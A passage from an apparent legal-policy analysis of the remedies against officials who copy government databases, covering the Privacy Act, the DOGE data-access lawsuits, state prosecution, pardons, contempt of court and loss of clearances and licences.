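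Her obvious claim is against the agency under the Privacy Act. She would have to prove that her record was on the drive, that the agency wilfully broke the Act, and that this caused her loss. If she could link only the $150 to the copying, she would receive the $1,000 minimum. If she could also link the theft to it, she would receive $2,150. If her only harm was lost sleep, she would receive nothing. If she won, the agency would also have to pay her reasonable legal costs. She would normally have two years to sue.

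Proving the cause could be very difficult, because the thief might have obtained her details from one of many other data breaches. Showing that her record was on the drive could also be hard if the agency kept poor logs. Even GAO couldn't establish how much access DOGE teams had at the agencies it reviewed.

The teacher could also sue the employee for invasion of privacy under state law, which often allows damages for distress. Whether that claim can proceed depends largely on why the employee copied the database.

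| | Employee acting on orders | Employee acting for private gain |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act claim against the agency | Easier, because the order helps show that the agency acted wilfully | Harder, because the agency can say that the employee deceived it |
| State-law claim against the employee | The United States probably becomes the defendant | The employee probably has to pay, if they have enough money |
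| State prosecution | The employee may be immune | Immunity is unlikely |

An employee acting on orders therefore has almost nothing to fear from a civil suit, however much the agency has to pay. Someone who sells the data faces a greater threat, but may have no assets that a court could collect. An official who copies records to please a patron, without a clear order, falls between these two cases, and both sides could reasonably argue about whom the official meant to serve.

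The Westfall Act covers what people do as federal employees, so it would not protect someone who left the government and used the drive at a new company. A victim could also sue that company if it knowingly used the data.

### The lawsuits over DOGE's access

Most of the main lawsuits over DOGE ask judges to stop its access to data or undo the effects of that access. The plaintiffs rely largely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn unlawful agency decisions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represents federal workers suing OPM, says the judge let the workers seek an injunction through that law but not directly under the Privacy Act.

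The OPM case has gone furthest. Unions and federal workers sued in February 2025, and Judge Denise Cote blocked DOGE's access that June. On 20 October 2026, she ruled that OPM had broken the Privacy Act's rules on disclosure and security, according to The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026). OPM had given about 20 DOGE agents broad access to systems with records on tens of millions of current, former and prospective federal workers. The government said DOGE needed this access to modernise the agency, but earlier modernisation projects had been done without it. Rogelberg (2026), in *Judge*, quotes Cote as saying that the defendants "barely defend" the legality of what they did.

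The government argued that the case was moot because no DOGE agent still had access to the plaintiffs' records. It also said OPM had found no evidence that anyone had extracted or improperly shared the data. Cote was not convinced that the government had ruled out a repeat. She thought the timing of OPM's improvements suggested that the agency was responding to court deadlines, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026). She has not yet chosen a remedy. The workers want OPM to delete any extracted data, and Trujillo (2026), in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*, says the agency should clean up the "cybersecurity mess" it created.

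The ruling is a clear defeat for OPM, but it came 20 months after the lawsuit began and doesn't make any DOGE agent pay damages. Cote also rejected a claim that DOGE itself had exceeded its legal powers. Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Workers Must Be Named in Data Access Lawsuit, Judge Orders* (2026) reported that she did order the government to name 16 of the agents. Being named may worry even someone who expects a pardon, especially if they want to work elsewhere later.

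The Social Security case began the same month. Judge Ellen Hollander in Maryland blocked DOGE's access to identifiable records in March 2025 and ordered it to delete what it held. In June, the Supreme Court suspended her injunction during the appeal in *SSA v. AFSCME* and allowed members of SSA's DOGE team to see the records "in order for those members to do their work". The order was temporary and did not settle whether the access was lawful.

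In April 2026, the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, voted nine to six to cancel the injunction in *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026). But a different group of nine judges agreed that the plaintiffs had suffered a real injury and could sue, even if nobody had misused their data. Judge Toby Heytens compared DOGE to a janitor who reads a psychiatric patient's private journal after the psychiatrist hands it over without permission. The janitor's reading harms the patient, even though the patient has no objection to the psychiatrist reading it.

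The reason for cancelling the injunction shows how the weak damages remedy can make other protection harder to get. Courts grant such early injunctions only to prevent harm they couldn't repair later. Heytens thought the plaintiffs hadn't shown such harm, partly because they might eventually receive Privacy Act damages, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary. But most of the plaintiff organisations' seven million members would probably struggle to prove a financial loss. Only two other judges joined this part of Heytens's opinion, so its reasoning may have limited influence on later cases.

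The ruling also overturned part of an August 2025 decision that had made early injunctions against DOGE even harder to obtain. In that decision, a divided panel of the same court had suggested multiplying together a plaintiff's chances of winning each issue. A plaintiff with a 75% chance on each of five independent issues would then have only a 24% chance overall. The full court rejected this method as unhelpful and too mechanical.

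Hollander reopened the Social Security case within days and allowed discovery, in which the plaintiffs can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. In her order for the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, she noted that the appeals court had called the government's admissions about DOGE "alarming". One appeals judge added that Hollander could consider the whistleblower's report about the thumb drive when deciding whether to grant a permanent injunction.

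The Social Security Administration's *Defendants' Motion to Rescind or Stay the Court's April 14 Order* (2026) objected that the agency no longer had a DOGE team and that the lawsuit was about access, not misuse. In June, Hollander refused to withdraw the order. The government has also asked her to dismiss the case, according to Democracy Forward's *Stopping DOGE’s Unlawful Seizure of Americans’ Social Security Data*. Discovery is probably the best chance of learning what happened to the data without relying on the inspector general.

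Two cases in Washington, D.C., also remain important:

- In March 2026, Judge Christopher Cooper let federal employees pursue a Privacy Act claim and begin discovery, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit By Fed Workers Allowed to Move Forward* (2026). A judge there has since declined to reconsider a March ruling in what appears to be the same case, a proposed class action, as Law360's *DOGE Data-Privacy Suit Survives Reconsideration Bid* reported.
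- Judge John Bates refused on 31 March 2026 to decide a case about Labor Department records without a trial, because the two sides still disagreed about basic facts. Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status* explains that much depends on whether DOGE staff were employees of the agencies they worked at. If they were, the agencies can more easily rely on the exception for staff who need a record for their work.

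In October 2026, the Supreme Court also agreed to hear a case about whether DOGE must release its records to the public. A ruling in favor of disclosure could help future plaintiffs find out who had access to their data.

### State prosecution

State prosecutors can charge an insider whom the president has pardoned, and state laws sometimes cover more than federal ones. California, for example, makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer and copy data from it without permission. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that this law can apply even to people who were allowed to log in. It could therefore cover an AI researcher who is allowed to read a model's weights but not copy them. The federal computer fraud law probably doesn't.

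Federal officials have another defence, because states can't punish them for doing what federal law authorises. The Supreme Court established this in *In re Neagle* (1890). A deputy marshal had shot a man who was attacking one of the court's justices during a train journey through California. The state charged the marshal with murder, but the court ordered his release. Judges now generally ask whether federal law authorised the act and whether the officer did no more than was necessary and proper.

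A DOGE worker who opened Social Security records at the office after the Supreme Court's 2025 order would have a strong defence against state prosecution. The defence would be much weaker for a worker who took the records home to sell. An order from a superior helps only if the superior had legal authority to give it, although judges may be sympathetic to a junior employee who reasonably believed the order was lawful. Engineers at private AI companies normally can't use this defence, so state prosecution is a better substitute for federal prosecution in their case.

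Federal officials can often move a state prosecution to federal court. The state still prosecutes the case there under its own law, and the president can't pardon a conviction. However, state prosecutors may lack evidence, because federal agencies can often refuse to let their staff testify or hand over documents in state proceedings. An agency head who protects an insider could therefore withhold the logs that prosecutors need.

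State law can also block a second prosecution. Paul Manafort, Trump's former campaign chairman, had already been convicted of federal fraud when Manhattan prosecutors charged him over some of the same conduct. New York's courts dismissed the charges because the state gave more protection against double prosecution than the US Constitution does. Trump then pardoned his federal crimes. New York had already changed its law to allow more prosecutions of people with certain ties to the president who pardons them. Other states with similar protections could make the same change, but they would need to act before an insider relies on those protections.

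### Contempt of court

A judge can hold someone in contempt for disobeying a court order. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience, while civil contempt pressures someone to obey or compensates the other side.

The Supreme Court decided in *Ex parte Grossman* (1925) that presidents can pardon criminal contempt. Philip Grossman had kept selling alcohol in Chicago during Prohibition after a judge ordered him to stop, and was sentenced to a year in prison. President Coolidge reduced the sentence to a fine, but the trial court sent Grossman to prison anyway. The Supreme Court freed him, but explained that a pardon can't stop penalties for civil contempt, because they exist to benefit the other party.

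If a judge ordered a former official to hand over a drive and imposed a fine of $5,000 for each day of delay, the official would owe $150,000 after 30 days. The judge could also jail the official until they complied. A pardon would not end either penalty. Both would end once the official handed over the drive, even if they had secretly kept another copy. Civil contempt is therefore useful for recovering data or stopping further use of it, but it is a poor deterrent to copying it.

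Law360 reported that discovery in the Social Security case covers allegations that DOGE ignored Hollander's orders. Those orders no longer apply, so she can't use civil contempt to enforce them. If someone did deliberately disobey them, the main penalty left would probably be criminal contempt, which the president could pardon.

Judges have also found it hard to punish the government itself. In a 2018 study of federal contempt cases, law professor Nicholas Parrillo found that higher courts nearly always blocked fines or imprisonment. But he thought a finding of contempt still mattered, because officials and agencies cared about the shame of it. An official whose patron openly attacks judges may care much less.

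### Jobs, clearances and licences

Someone who receives a pardon can still lose a government job or security clearance. But the agency head usually decides whether to discipline an employee, and the president has broad control over clearances. On his first day back in office in 2025, Trump ordered interim clearances for people on a list from his lawyers, without waiting for the usual background checks. Courts rarely overrule decisions about clearances. The threat of dismissal also does little to deter temporary staff who already plan to leave, as many DOGE workers did.

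Professional licences are harder for a president to protect because state courts and licensing boards control them. Rudy Giuliani, Trump's former lawyer, lost his New York law licence in 2024, and a federal pardon the next year did not restore it. The risk of losing a licence could make a government lawyer hesitate to approve unlawful access to a database, but software engineers generally don't need one to work.

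| Penalty | Who decides | How a president could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| State prosecution | State prosecutors and courts | Agencies could withhold evidence |
| Civil contempt | Federal judges | The US Marshals, who enforce it, belong to the Justice Department |
| Criminal contempt | Federal judges | By issuing a pardon |
| Dismissal from a federal job | The agency head | By telling the agency head not to act |
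| Loss of a security clearance | The agency, under the president's rules | By ordering the agency to grant or keep it |
| Loss of a professional licence | State courts or boards | Very little direct influence |

A governor who supports the president may be able to pardon the insider, and a local prosecutor may not want the case for political reasons. But an insider who copied a national database may have broken the law in more than one state, so a pardon from one governor might not protect them from prosecution in another.

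A new president also takes control of government jobs and clearances. A later administration can refuse to employ or clear someone because of what they did, even if a pardon prevents it from prosecuting them. This could deter a young official who wants a long career in government or at a defence contractor, but it would hardly matter to someone who expects to make enough money from the data to retire.
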